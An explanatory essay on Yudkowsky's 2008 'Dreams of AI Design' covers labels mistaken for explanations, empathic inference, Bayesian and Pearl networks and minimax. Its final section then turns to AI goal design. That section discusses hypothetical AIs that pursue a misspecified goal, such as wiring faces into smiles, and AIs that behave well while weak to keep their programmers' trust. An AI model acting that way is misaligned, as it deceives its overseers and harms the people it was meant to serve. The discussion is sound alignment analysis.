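# Yudkowsky's "Dreams of AI Design" (2008): how AI designers mistake labels for explanations

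## The 2008 essay and the AI programs it criticised

*Dreams of AI Design* is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky about a mistake he thought was common among people who want to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with a mind as broadly capable as a human one. He wrote that these people name the parts of a design after human faculties, imagine how a person with those faculties would act, and then believe they know how the machine will work. He countered that AI "is fundamentally about reducing the mental to the non-mental." He meant explaining something mental, such as a good chess move, in terms of non-mental parts that a programmer could build from.

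Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, gave his affiliation as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Palo Alto, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His main concern was what he called Friendly AI, an AI far more capable than humans whose goals are reliably good for them. He did much of his thinking in public on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Later in 2008 the two argued there over how suddenly AI would advance, and they and colleagues collected the exchange as a book. Geddes (2008), who followed the blog and disagreed with Yudkowsky, wrote *The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, an imaginary dialogue in which a machine of the year 2100 rebuts him point by point.

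Yudkowsky posted the essay on 26 August 2008. The timestamp on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong (the site that inherited his posts), is 4:04 a.m. on 27 August, which was still the evening of the 26th in California if the archive uses universal time. He was writing roughly one post a day that month, and the essay relies on the posts around it more than a stand-alone article would. It came just after "Three Fallacies of Teleology", on the habit of explaining events by their purposes, and about eighteen hours before "Against Modal Logics", on philosophers' formal logics of possibility. GreaterWrong's list shows that he added "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" and "Dreams of Friendliness" before the end of the month.

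In 2015 the essay reappeared in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, the book edition of the posts that readers call the Sequences. It is in the part titled "Fake Preferences" in *Mere Goodness*, the fifth of the book's six volumes. The posts are in a different order from the original. On Read the Sequences, a website that carries the book's text, the essay follows "Detached Lever Fallacy", which was posted four weeks earlier, and precedes "The Design Space of Minds-in-General". The new order helps readers because Yudkowsky mentions "detached levers" in the essay without explaining them.

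### What the designs looked like

One of his targets was the semantic network, a hand-written store of linked symbols. To represent facts about food, a programmer would type lines such as (apple is-a fruit) and (fruit is-a food), usually in LISP, for decades the standard programming language of AI research. A LISP symbol is little more than a name, so without further code the machine can do little with symbols except check whether two of them are the same.

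Other designers drew diagrams. A typical one might have arrows leading from a box labelled PERCEPTION to one labelled MEMORY and then to one labelled REASONING, with no explanation of what happens inside them. Yudkowsky's example was the work of Arthur T. Murray, an amateur who promoted his theory of the mind on internet forums for years under the name Mentifex.

He was no kinder to the builder who promises a "massively parallel neural net, just like the human brain." A neural network is a program of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths come from training on data. The trouble, for Yudkowsky, lay in the comparison with the brain, which took the place of any account of what the network would compute. Publicists had been making that comparison for half a century. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recalls a *New York Times* report of 1958 on the perceptron,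 an early and very simple network. The US Navy expected its descendants to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and "be conscious" of their existence. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how limited a range of problems perceptrons could solve. (Much larger networks of the same family later succeeded, which is a real difficulty for this part of his case.)

### Taking the names out

The semantic network is the easiest of these to test, because we can write out a complete example and see what it does. Suppose a program holds the lines (apple is-a fruit) and (fruit is-a food), and has a single rule: from (X is-a Y) and (Y is-a Z), add (X is-a Z). When someone asks whether an apple is a food, the program finds the line that starts with "apple" and ends in "fruit", then the line that starts with "fruit" and ends in "food". It applies the rule, adds (apple is-a food) and prints "yes". This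 looks like a small piece of knowledge about apples.

We can replace each word with a meaningless label wherever it occurs in the stored lines, the rule and the question. "Apple" becomes G1, "fruit" G2, "food" G3 and "is-a" G4.

| | With English names | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| First stored line | (apple is-a fruit) | (G1 G4 G2) |
| Second stored line | (fruit is-a food) | (G2 G4 G3) |
| Line the program adds | (apple is-a food) | (G1 G4 G3) |

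The program makes the same comparisons in the same order and prints "yes" again, because it only ever checked whether one word matched another. But the person at the screen can no longer tell what the program is about. G1, G2 and G3 could be Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, with G4 meaning "comes before", or a suburb, a city and a country, with G4 meaning "lies inside". Both readings fit the two lines and the rule as well as the fruit reading does, so whatever the program seemed to know about apples came from the reader.

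A two-line example is easy to criticise. Far fewer readings would fit a network with a million links, and a patient outsider might recover some of the names from the pattern alone. In *Truly Part of You*, another post in the Sequences, Yudkowsky wrote that with every name scrambled "you would be completely unable to figure out" what a formula meant, but his formula contained only one link. Even if an outsider recovered every name, they would have only the words, and the program would be no closer to picking an apple out of a bowl.

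In *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with a television story he heard from someone at a science-fiction convention. The heroes have to steer their ship around asteroids, while their alien enemies can dematerialise and fly straight through. After the heroes capture an alien ship, their captain finds a lever on the bridge, decides that it must make the ship dematerialise, pries it off and takes it back to his own ship. In the show, his ship can dematerialise from then on. In reality, the lever would do nothing, because the machinery it controlled would still be in the alien ship.

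The word "apple" is a lever of this kind. People who read it have seen, held and eaten apples. They can recognise a new one from an odd angle, and their brains store the movements for picking it up. The word activates all of this in anyone with a similar brain, but in a semantic network it triggers a comparison of symbols. Yudkowsky reasoned that if carbon can do the rest, silicon presumably can too, but someone first has to study the hidden machinery and build it.

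Yudkowsky also offered an explanation of why clever people overlook the mental machinery that responds to words. We notice the word "apple" because we hear it only some of the time. The machinery that responds to it is always running, and most people don't know they have a temporal cortex. A programmer who sets out to copy human knowledge therefore copies the words, which are easier to notice.

In *Truly Part of You*, Yudkowsky proposed telling a lever from a working mechanism by deleting a piece of knowledge and seeing whether the system can recover it. A program that only stores the line Plus-Of(Seven, Six) = Thirteen fails, because a human has to type the line in again. A program that can add would work out the sum again, along with sums that nobody had ever typed in.

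### McDermott's earlier attack

The renaming test is more than thirty years older than the essay, and Yudkowsky credited it in other posts to the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott. McDermott (1976) began *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* by admitting that AI had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery." The six-page article appeared in a professional newsletter, and the philosopher John Haugeland reprinted it in the 1981 anthology *Mind Design*.

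McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonic" for a suggestive name, such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, that records what the programmer hopes a piece of code will do. He considered it good practice to name code after its purpose in ordinary programming. A programmer who calls a routine SORT already knows several ways to sort and is choosing among them. But someone who sets out to write an "understanding" program hopes to produce the first one that works, so calling its main loop UNDERSTAND assumes success in advance. In the passage that Mitchell quotes, such a researcher "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and is most likely to mislead himself.

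The remedy was to call the loop G0034 and then try to persuade anyone that G0034 carries out some part of understanding. Or the researcher could choose a name that describes what the code does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, if his theory is that understanding consists of finding where paths through a network of nodes meet. The descriptive name seems better, since it states the theory and lets a reader judge whether it is plausible. McDermott ran the same test on a semantic network that linked HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND by an is-a arrow. He renamed the second symbol G1073 and remarked that the result "looks much more dubious." Yudkowsky's version in *Truly Part of You* goes further and scrambles every name.

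McDermott criticised well-known work, such as the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. He considered it by then a rather stupid program for solving puzzles, and thought its name had caused a lot of needless excitement. According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he thought it should have been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

McDermott also criticised his own work. In *Why Conniving is Better than Planning*, a 1972 memo, he and Gerald Sussman had attacked PLANNER, a programming language that automatically backed up and tried another option whenever one failed. They objected that this hid what the program was doing and encouraged inefficient methods, and that PLANNER's basic commands had "powerful names whose power is only superficial." They offered their own language, CONNIVER, as an alternative. By 1976 McDermott had found that CONNIVER had misleading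 names too. It could keep several databases at once, and its designers had called these "contexts", as if they made it simple to understand a sentence in context.

McDermott's paper criticises three bad habits, and Paine (2009), in a column that borrows its title, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, notes that McDermott admitted to all of them. One is the use of wishful names. Another is the belief that a program's parts would solve their problems if only they could talk to one another in English. The third is treating a list of the faults in version one as though it were version two. Paine recommends the pages on "is-a" links to any programmer who organises software with them. Such links are useful when nobody mistakes them for knowledge.

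### What the essay does not establish

Yudkowsky's essay discusses few specific cases compared with McDermott's paper. McDermott criticised programs that his colleagues had written and could defend, and he conceded at the end that most people in AI were responsible workers who produced good work despite the pitfalls. Yudkowsky named Mentifex, but otherwise wrote about "AGI wannabes" and about people he knew who traced intelligence to commonsense knowledge, massive parallelism or some other favourite ingredient. He did not analyse any failed project in detail, gave no figures, and offered no evidence for his claim that such builders are "shocked" to find that nothing much happens.

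Some of the missing evidence comes from Mitchell's account of the expert systems of the 1980s, programs built from rules that human specialists had written down. They broke in situations their developers had not foreseen, because the specialists had relied on common sense that the rules left out. This is close to what the lever story would lead us to expect, but it does not show that the names caused the failures. The names may explain why people were overconfident, but they explain less about why the programs did not work. The same rules under labels like G0034 would have failed in the same places, and a team that knew how little its symbols meant could still have found no way to write common sense down.

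The essay also does not fairly represent AI research in 2008. According to Mitchell, the growing part of the field in those years was machine learning, whose practitioners used statistical methods to build systems for specific tasks and often wanted to distance themselves from the term "AI". Yudkowsky was addressing the smaller, more ambitious group who meant to build a whole mind.

Most of "Dreams of AI Design" deals with an early step in the error, in which a designer with only an empty label still manages to predict what the machine will do. Yudkowsky attributes this to empathic inference, in which the designer runs his own brain as if it were in the machine's place. He discusses labels in only a few sentences near the end, on LISP tokens and boxes with arrows between them. Later readers have sometimes taken the essay to be mainly about suggestive names, though neither that phrase nor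 McDermott's name appears in it.

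## How imagining a mind passes for explaining it, and what a real explanation looks like

Yudkowsky opens the essay, in the version on Read the Sequences, by arguing that living inside a mind for twenty or thirty years does not teach someone how minds work. We are unaware of nearly all of the brain's work, and we feel nothing when we hand it a task. We can recognise a friend's face, or hear half a joke and guess the rest, but we could not write down the procedure for either.

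In *Probability Theory* (2003), a book Yudkowsky admired, the physicist Jaynes makes a similar point with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jeweller's broken window with a bag of jewellery. The policeman decides at once that the man is a thief. He has not deduced this, since the man could be the owner, home from a masquerade party without his key, and a passing truck could have thrown up the stone that broke the glass. The policeman is drawing on what police officers in general have learned from such scenes. Jaynes remarked of this reasoning that "we conceal how complicated it really is by calling it common sense."

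### From a mood to a box in a diagram

We use the same unseen machinery to predict other people. To guess how a colleague will take bad news, we imagine receiving it ourselves and notice how we feel. In *Sympathetic Minds*, another post in the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued that people have little choice but to use this method, called empathic inference. One might work out a car's behaviour from scratch, but a brain is too complex for anyone to do that in a lifetime. Instead, because our own brains are very similar, we can put them into roughly the same state as the other person's and see what they do.

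Philosophers of mind call a close relative of this view simulation theory. Opponents of simulation theory hold that we understand one another through an unspoken theory of how people behave. Yudkowsky's argument works on either view, because we can't inspect the simulation or the unspoken theory.

A designer wants to build a contemplative machine, one that thinks before it acts. She draws a box, labels it CONTEMPLATION, and asks herself what the machine will do when a stranger offers it a bargain that expires at midnight. She imagines being in a calm, thoughtful mood and easily concludes that the machine will wonder why there is a hurry and wait until morning to decide. She can answer many other questions the same way. Her answers are detailed and consistent, and they would probably be right about a contemplative person, so she feels that she knows how the machine works. But she got all of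 them by putting her own brain in a contemplative mood. She has learned nothing about what is in the box, so she doesn't know how to start programming it.

Yudkowsky grants that empathic inference may be more efficient than modelling a brain neuron by neuron. It works well for predicting people, but a designer cannot use it to build a mind, because she cannot install her own brain in the machine. It is also unreliable for predicting a machine that works differently from her. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky wrote that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Anyone who tries to predict such a mind by imagining themselves in its place will usually get "a generally wrong, anthropomorphic answer."

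Yudkowsky's first example of the error is a joke about Aristotle, who thought that the brain cooled the blood and that humans, with their large brains, were calmer and more contemplative as a result. An engineer who believed this might try to make a computer contemplative by cooling it. This wouldn't work even if cool blood did make people contemplative, because we would only know how to change the mood of a creature that could already contemplate. Similarly, we know that coffee makes people alert, but it wouldn't make a computer alert. We would still have to imagine the mood to say what a contemplative person would do.

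Yudkowsky calls this a fake reduction, a statement that looks like a physical explanation of something mental but leaves the mental word unexplained. He suspects Aristotle of a similar mistake in explaining events by their purposes. To predict an object this way, we ask what it would do if it could make plans, and we use our own planning machinery to answer.

### "It emerges from neurons"

Nobody today is fooled by the cooled-blood explanation, but Yudkowsky also gave a harder case, one that most scientists would accept. It says that a great many neurons, each purely electrical and chemical, combine into a network from which contemplativeness emerges. He counted this as a fake reduction too, because people who believe it still have to imagine being contemplative to predict what a contemplative person will do. He pictured their belief as an arrow labelled "emergence" from a box labelled "lotsa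 neurons" to a remembered feeling.

Yudkowsky had made the general case a year earlier in *The Futility of Emergence*. He accepted saying that chemistry "emerges from" the interactions of atoms, because quantum electrodynamics is a specific model of those interactions that people can judge on its merits. He objected to the noun "emergence" by itself, because it applies to everything larger than a quark. One of his exercises is to delete the word "emergent" from a sentence and see whether the meaning changes. When a commenter offered superconductivity and ferromagnetism as perfect examples of emergence, Yudkowsky agreed and added that non-superconductivity and non-ferromagnetism were emergent too.

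A reader commented on LessWrong in 2012 that Yudkowsky was asking too much of the word "emergence." The reader wrote that it was never supposed to be a complete answer, and that naming what something emerges from narrows the range of possible answers and focuses the question of how it emerges. This is true, and Yudkowsky gives it too little credit. "It comes from neurons" directs an investigator to the brain's cells and their connections, and away from Aristotle's idea that the brain cools the blood. Other readers have added that the word rules out a central controller or a deliberate designer.

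Saying that behaviour emerges from neurons narrows the search for its cause but does not predict the behaviour. Calm people and rash people both have neurons. If a man we had called contemplative threw a chair through a window, we could say just as confidently that this had emerged from his neurons. A programmer working from this statement could perhaps simulate a large number of neurons, but would not know how to connect them.

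Models of starling flocks show what imagining a mind leaves out. *A better way of thinking about emergence* (2023) describes how researchers explain these flocks with agent-based models, programs in which each simulated bird follows its own rules. The models cover the birds' behaviour as well as the flock's motion and changes in density. Most people may be surprised that such a model behaves like a flock, but they can run it and see, without imagining what it is like to be a flock.

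### Evidence without the feeling of evidence

The essay's examples of real reductions come from probability theory and computer science. They cover weighing evidence, taking back a conclusion and finding a good move, all of which people do without knowing how.

We can say that evidence is whatever justifies a belief, and that a justified belief is one more likely to be true, but we are still relying on our own sense of what is convincing. Bayes's theorem gets us out of the circle. For a hypothesis H and an observation E, it is:

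P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the observation, and P(H|E) is its probability afterwards. P(E|H) is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the observation. Yudkowsky uses an equivalent form, in which the odds on H after the observation are the odds before it multiplied by P(E|H) / P(E|¬H), where ¬H means that H is false.

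In one of Jaynes's examples, the sky is cloudy at 9:45 and the question is whether it will rain by 10. He gives no figures, so let us suppose it rains on 10 mornings in 100, and clouds come first on 9 of those 10. Clouds also appear on 27 of the 90 dry mornings. Of the 36 cloudy mornings, 9 are wet, so seeing clouds raises the probability of rain from 10% to 25%.

The odds of rain start at 1 to 9. Clouds appear on 90% of wet mornings and 30% of dry ones, a ratio of 3, so seeing clouds changes the odds to 3 to 9. If clouds were equally common on both, the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change. The ratio determines whether clouds are evidence of rain and how strong that evidence is, and a program can calculate it without any sense of what is convincing.

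Jaynes derived the rules of probability without empathic inference. He thought the question of how human brains reason was full of "emotion and grotesque misunderstandings", and asked instead how to build a robot that reasons usefully from clearly defined principles. He set a few requirements that he thought any rational person would accept, and derived the rules from them. We can then compare the robot's reasoning with our own. If we find a strong resemblance, Jaynes wrote, it will be "an accomplishment of the theory, not a premise", whereas the designer of the contemplation box assumed the resemblance from the start.

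Yudkowsky called the theorem only the first step. Somebody has to think of rain before anyone can calculate its probability, and saying that hypotheses come from creativity would be another fake reduction. He also asked what a hypothesis is, given that no atom is a hypothesis. Jaynes's robot accepts only propositions that have a definite meaning and are either true or false, and a human must supply them. In a footnote, Jaynes was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought his rules automatically provided a mathematical equivalent of grasping what a proposition means.

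### The burglar alarm

The computer scientist Judea Pearl invented an example of taking back a conclusion. You are at work and learn that your burglar alarm at home has gone off, so you suspect a burglary. Then you hear there has been a small earthquake, and you relax, although nobody has told you anything new about burglars. In ordinary logic, a new fact never cancels a conclusion that follows from the old ones, so a program that uses only ordinary logic cannot easily copy your change of mind.

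Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig work through the example in their textbook chapter *Probabilistic Reasoning*. The probability of a burglary is 0.001 and that of an earthquake is 0.002, and neither affects the other. If we take these as chances for a single night, a million nights would look like this:

| What happens | Nights | Probability of an alarm | Nights with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
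| Burglary only | 998 | 0.94 | 938 |
| Earthquake only | 1,998 | 0.29 | 579 |
| Neither | 997,002 | 0.001 | 997 |

The alarm sounds on about 2,516 nights, and there is a burglary on 940 of them, so the probability of a burglary given the alarm is 940 divided by 2,516, or about 0.37. If we then learn that there was also an earthquake, only about 581 of those nights remain possible, and roughly 2 of them had a burglary. The probability falls to about 0.003, not far above its value before the alarm.

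Pearl (1986) showed in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* how to read this pattern from a diagram. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow pointing to the alarm. Until we hear about the alarm, learning about one doesn't change how likely the other is. Once we know that the alarm has sounded, evidence for an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because an earthquake could explain the alarm.

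The opposite happens when one cause has two effects. Suppose that two neighbours, John and Mary, have promised to phone if they hear the alarm. A call from John makes a call from Mary more likely. But if we already know that the alarm is ringing, John's call doesn't change the probability that Mary will phone. Two things that are independent once we know a third are called conditionally independent. Conditional independence greatly reduces the number of probabilities we have to specify. A full table for 30 yes-or-no variables has more than a billion entries, but a network in which each variable depends directly on five others needs only 960 numbers.

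Pearl's diagrams have labels and arrows, like the designs that Yudkowsky ridiculed, but each box also has a table of probabilities that anyone can calculate with. If we renamed everything, as with the apple network, the probability would still fall from 0.37 to 0.003. But nobody could tell that the program was about burglars, because the network is a theory of how to revise beliefs and contains nothing about what a burglary is.

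People still have to supply the variables and the arrows. Pearl wrote in 1986 that where an expert has only an intuitive understanding, the direct influences on each variable "must be selected judgmentally." In *Engines of Evidence*, Pearl (2016) described an expert putting in "his or her perception of the domain." The network does not fully explain "cause" either, although the essay introduces it as an example of reasoning about causes. In *Probabilistic Reasoning*, Russell and Norvig rebuild the network starting from the phone calls, with arrows from the calls to the alarm and from the alarm to the burglary. The new network needs two more arrows but can represent the same probabilities, so the probabilities alone do not determine which event causes which.

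### A good move

Describing a good chess move as a sound one, or one that is likely to win, doesn't help a programmer at all. Minimax search does help, because it works backwards from positions that the program can score. Suppose we can play move A or move B, and our opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions worth 3 or 9 to us, and the replies to B lead to positions worth 5 or 6. Our opponent will choose the reply that is worst for us, so A is worth 3, B is worth 5, and we should play B. If we averaged the replies instead, we would prefer A, by 6 to 5.5, and end up with 3.

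The program repeats this through a tree of moves and replies, taking the lowest score wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever we do. It predicts the other player by taking a minimum, without empathic inference. But it treats every opponent as infallible. Against a beginner who would miss the reply worth 3, A could be the better move.

A chess program also cannot follow the tree to the end of most games, because there are far too many positions. It has to stop early and score the positions it has reached. In 2008 programmers still wrote most of the scoring rules by hand, for instance by counting a rook as five pawns, so the rules contained part of the human sense of a good position.

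Yudkowsky also objected to defining intelligence as solving problems or achieving goals, as many AI researchers do. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he argued that electrons have no goals, and that people who picture a goal picture someone wanting something. He considered this "still empathic language" and preferred to describe intelligence as "squeezing the future into a constrained region." This description doesn't refer to wanting, but unlike minimax, it doesn't give a programmer a procedure to implement.

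### Explaining an AI without pointing to humans

Towards the end of the essay, Yudkowsky advises investors to keep their money if a builder promises that an AI will do something "just like humans". They should claim never to have seen a human brain, then ask what the AI does and why the builder believes it will do it, "without pointing to humans as an example." He compares this with flight, where a plane of a given design would fly just as well if birds had never existed.

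Designers can still take ideas from birds or brains. Pearl wanted a computational model of how people reason, and Jaynes pointed to the human brain to answer people who doubted that a machine could think, but neither needed the brain as a reason to trust the equations.

In the comments on the post, Robin Hanson objected that the advice was wrong for whole brain emulation, a proposal to scan a particular brain and run a copy of it as software. He said such a project would use the brain's actual abilities, not a vague analogy. Yudkowsky replied that he would not advise investors to fund a flying machine that emulated a bird. Hanson answered that if planes had been hard enough to design, people might well have flown that way first. Hanson was right that emulation relies on more than a vague analogy, because someone who copies a working machine closely enough has a reason to expect the copy to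 work. They still have to find out which features of a neuron the copy needs.

Ben Goertzel, the research director at Yudkowsky's own institute, also replied. He thought his OpenCogPrime design could reach human level in perhaps three to ten years with enough funding. He wrote that he had no mathematical proof of this and might be wrong, but not because of any "simple cognitive error." The essay's examples do not cover a case like his, in which a builder has a worked-out plan but relies on judgment to claim that the whole system will be intelligent. A strict investor would have turned away every AGI project of the time, including that of Yudkowsky, who told another commenter that if he knew what code to write, he would already be writing it.

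A second LessWrong comment from 2012, on the advice to investors, thought they should simply say "Be Specific." Human performance can be a good target. For example, a builder might promise a chat program that passes for human about as often as the average human does in specified versions of the Turing test, where judges try to tell a person from a machine by conversation. Anyone could check whether the program had succeeded, and a builder who had only a labelled box would soon be in difficulty.

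This is a better way to state what an AI should do, since an investor who followed Yudkowsky's wording too closely might reject a clear goal because it mentioned people. But a clear goal is no reason to expect success. The designer of the contemplation box could accept the chat program as her target and still not know what to program. Once a system exists, test results can make up for a missing explanation, as they have for learned systems that nobody can explain in the way Yudkowsky wanted. An investor deciding before there is anything to test still needs to ask why the design should work.

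## Why the same error is worse when designing an AI's goals

The designer of the contemplation box will learn fairly soon that she has a problem, because she won't have a working machine. An engineer who can build a capable machine but defines its goal with a word like "happiness" gets no such warning. His machine learns and plans well, and it may please everyone who tests it while pursuing a goal he didn't intend. He may not notice until the machine has options that nobody tested.

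Yudkowsky made the argument about goals in posts from the weeks before and after "Dreams of AI Design", not in the essay itself. The essay is about why AI projects fail to produce a mind, and a reader could accept all of it without worrying about a project that succeeded.

### Raising an AI with loving parents

People often told Yudkowsky that an AI would turn out kind if, like a child, it had kind and occasionally strict parents. He answered them in "Detached Lever Fallacy", which tells the story of a stolen lever. Parental kindness is another such lever, and it works on children because they evolved to respond to it.

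He compared this with an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather. It needs all the genes of an animal that is always furry, plus a way to sense the cold and turn on the growth. Someone who watched the coat appear might think the cold alone produced it. Yudkowsky thought people make this mistake about upbringing, and suggested that they try raising a fish as a Mormon. Children do more than copy what is around them. Those who grow up hearing a jumble of half-languages come to speak a creole, with a full grammar that the jumble lacked.

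Yudkowsky suggested that children return kindness for kindness because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce. An AI has no such ancestors. If its only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, being raised by loving parents won't change that goal. It might learn a lot about them, and even act affectionately when this would get it more paperclips.

Yudkowsky concluded that unconditional niceness would be easier to program than niceness that depends on a good upbringing, so anyone who cannot program the first cannot program the second. The coat example doesn't quite support this, because the animal's genes contain full instructions for the coat and the cold only triggers them, whereas an upbringing also supplies information. Children learn the vocabulary of Mandarin by listening, and a program that can learn any vocabulary this way may be simpler than one with a whole dictionary written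 in. An AI might likewise learn from its parents many details of what helps and hurts people, which no programmer could list. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI must get some information from its surroundings, but he thought the hard part was building the response that turns this information into the behaviour we want, and loving parents do not build that response.

### The smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, had proposed a way to build it in a 2001 journal article. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their source of reward, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had led to it. Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of failure in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.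 He asked whether such a machine, if it became powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this a contradiction because the imagined machine is intelligent enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face. He wrote that even simple neural networks could learn the difference, and he accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

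Yudkowsky's reply, which he later expanded into *Magical Categories* (2008), distinguished between telling two things apart and putting them in different classes. Any computer can tell that two photographs differ by comparing their pixels, but whether both show a smile depends on what the person sorting them wants the word to cover. For example, we say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is a painting. A superintelligence could know every difference between a molecular smiley face and a smiling person and still count both as smiles if its training had put the boundary of the category in the wrong place.

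Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story he had heard in several versions and never traced. Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then correctly sorted another 100 photographs they had held back. But on the Pentagon's own photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

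A small example shows why correct answers in training cannot establish that an AI has learned the intended meaning of "smile". An image of three pixels, each black or white, can take 8 forms, and there are 256 ways to sort those 8 into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels 5 of the images, 8 of the 256 sortings still agree with every label. Each of the 3 unlabeled images is a smile in four of those sortings and a non-smile in the other four. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. No realistic set of examples could narrow those sortings down to one.

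This arithmetic applies equally to every face recogniser that works, so it cannot show that the machine will choose a bad sorting. A learner succeeds because it favours some patterns over others before it sees any data, a tendency computer scientists call its inductive bias. Yudkowsky claimed that this bias may not match our preferences in cases unlike the training examples, and that making the learner bigger doesn't fix the mismatch. In *Two draft papers*, an email exchange about the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) told Hibbard that a network the size of a galaxy could have made the same mistake about the tanks.

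In the same exchange, Hibbard answered that people agree almost unanimously about what is a human and what is a smiley, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with people about categories would learn to agree with them. In 2004 he had already replaced the hard-wired recogniser with one that keeps learning from people's agreement. He had also tried to prevent some perverse results. For example, his AI would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people.

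The change was an improvement, because a system that can ask people about a new case does not have to guess from old photographs. Yudkowsky thought it only moved the problem, since the AI could now fill space with things it classed as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The rule about the dead has a different weakness, because somebody had to think of that failure in advance.

Yudkowsky had a better argument than the one about molecular smileys, because it holds even if Hibbard was right about recognition. An AI that counted exactly the expressions Hibbard would count could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles. We can usually take a smile as a sign of happiness because hardly anyone has the means or motive to manufacture smiles, but this AI would have both.

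Tests on an early version might not reveal the problem. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its builders hoped. One reader of the post added that an AI able to plan ahead would have a stronger reason to behave well. It would value its programmers' trust much more than the few smiles it earned from them, because that trust would later let it produce smiles in its own way.

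### Knowing what people meant

Hibbard later made his objection more general. In the *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), he argued to Luke Muehlhauser, then head of Yudkowsky's institute, that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn human values. He gave the example of language software, where programs using the grammar rules that linguists had spent generations writing down worked poorly, and programs that learned from large amounts of real text did better. Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn our values, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation."

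The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made the fullest case on Hibbard's side in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI with the goal of making people happy, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in pleasure, whether they like it or not. Loosemore argued that such a machine would know that its plan contradicted nearly everything people say about happiness, that programmers make mistakes, and that its own reasoning can go wrong. An intelligent system would therefore conclude that it had misread its goal. A system that went ahead anyway, he argued, could be expected to make similarly gross mistakes in the rest of its thinking, so it would be too incompetent to threaten anyone.

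Rob Bensinger, who worked at the same institute as Muehlhauser, had answered an earlier version of this argument in a 2013 post called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He argued that an AI might understand perfectly well what its programmers meant, but would act on that understanding only if they had built it to. Similarly, we know that natural selection gave us a sex drive because sex led to children, and we use contraception anyway.

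Loosemore was right about machines that treat their stated goal as a clue to what their makers wanted and keep looking for better clues, but he did not show that every capable machine would do this. His claim about incompetence is also doubtful, because mistakes about facts and mistakes in a goal have different consequences. A machine with false beliefs about steel will build bridges that fall down, and it can learn from the failures. If its goal is wrong, its plans can succeed every time, so it gets no evidence of the mistake.

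So the dispute is partly about what people will build. Loosemore thought a sensible designer would make the deferential kind of machine, while Yudkowsky's side would say nobody yet knew how. Hibbard had come to worry more about an AI that understood human values very well but served only its rich and powerful owners.

### An AI that only answers questions

Yudkowsky thought that Hibbard's plan resembled qualitative physics, a branch of AI that predicts events from rough links between causes and effects, such as "more heat makes the kettle boil". In Hibbard's plan, smiles reward the AI and happy people smile, so the AI is supposed to make people happy. Yudkowsky attacked this reasoning in "Qualitative Strategies of Friendliness" and, the next day, summarized three ways it can fail in "Dreams of Friendliness" (2008). The AI may find another way to produce smiles. Its category of happiness may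 include things that ours leaves out, such as tiny programs with their happiness counters set to huge numbers. Or it may produce real happiness but sacrifice everything else we value, by replacing humanity with beings who are content to spend all day in a little jar.

The second post is mainly about a proposal that seemed to avoid all this, which was to build a superintelligence that only answers questions and so supposedly needs no goals. Yudkowsky blamed the idea on empathic inference. When someone asks the time and we say "7:30", we don't feel that we are pursuing a goal, even though we wanted to answer, had bought a watch, and had learned as infants to turn our heads. A superintelligence would have to choose what to think about, gather information and improve its own code before it could give superhuman answers. He argued that it would need goals to do any of this well.

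This alone doesn't show that the answerer would be dangerous. The chess program in the previous section searches through a vast number of moves for a good one, but it doesn't make plans that affect the world, such as getting a faster computer. The danger Yudkowsky described comes from an answerer that also plans its own learning and rewrites itself, and a simpler one might do neither. A reader of the post thought the first machine of this kind would probably just forecast its next input.

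Other people told Yudkowsky to give the AI a goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any other effect. He pointed out that a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on everything around it. Every option, including doing nothing, would carry an infinite penalty, so the goal would give the AI no reason to prefer one to another. He admitted that he had picked a silly version, though it was one he had heard. Penalizing only large effects would avoid this problem, but the designer would then have to say which effects count as large and whether to count what people do with the answers.

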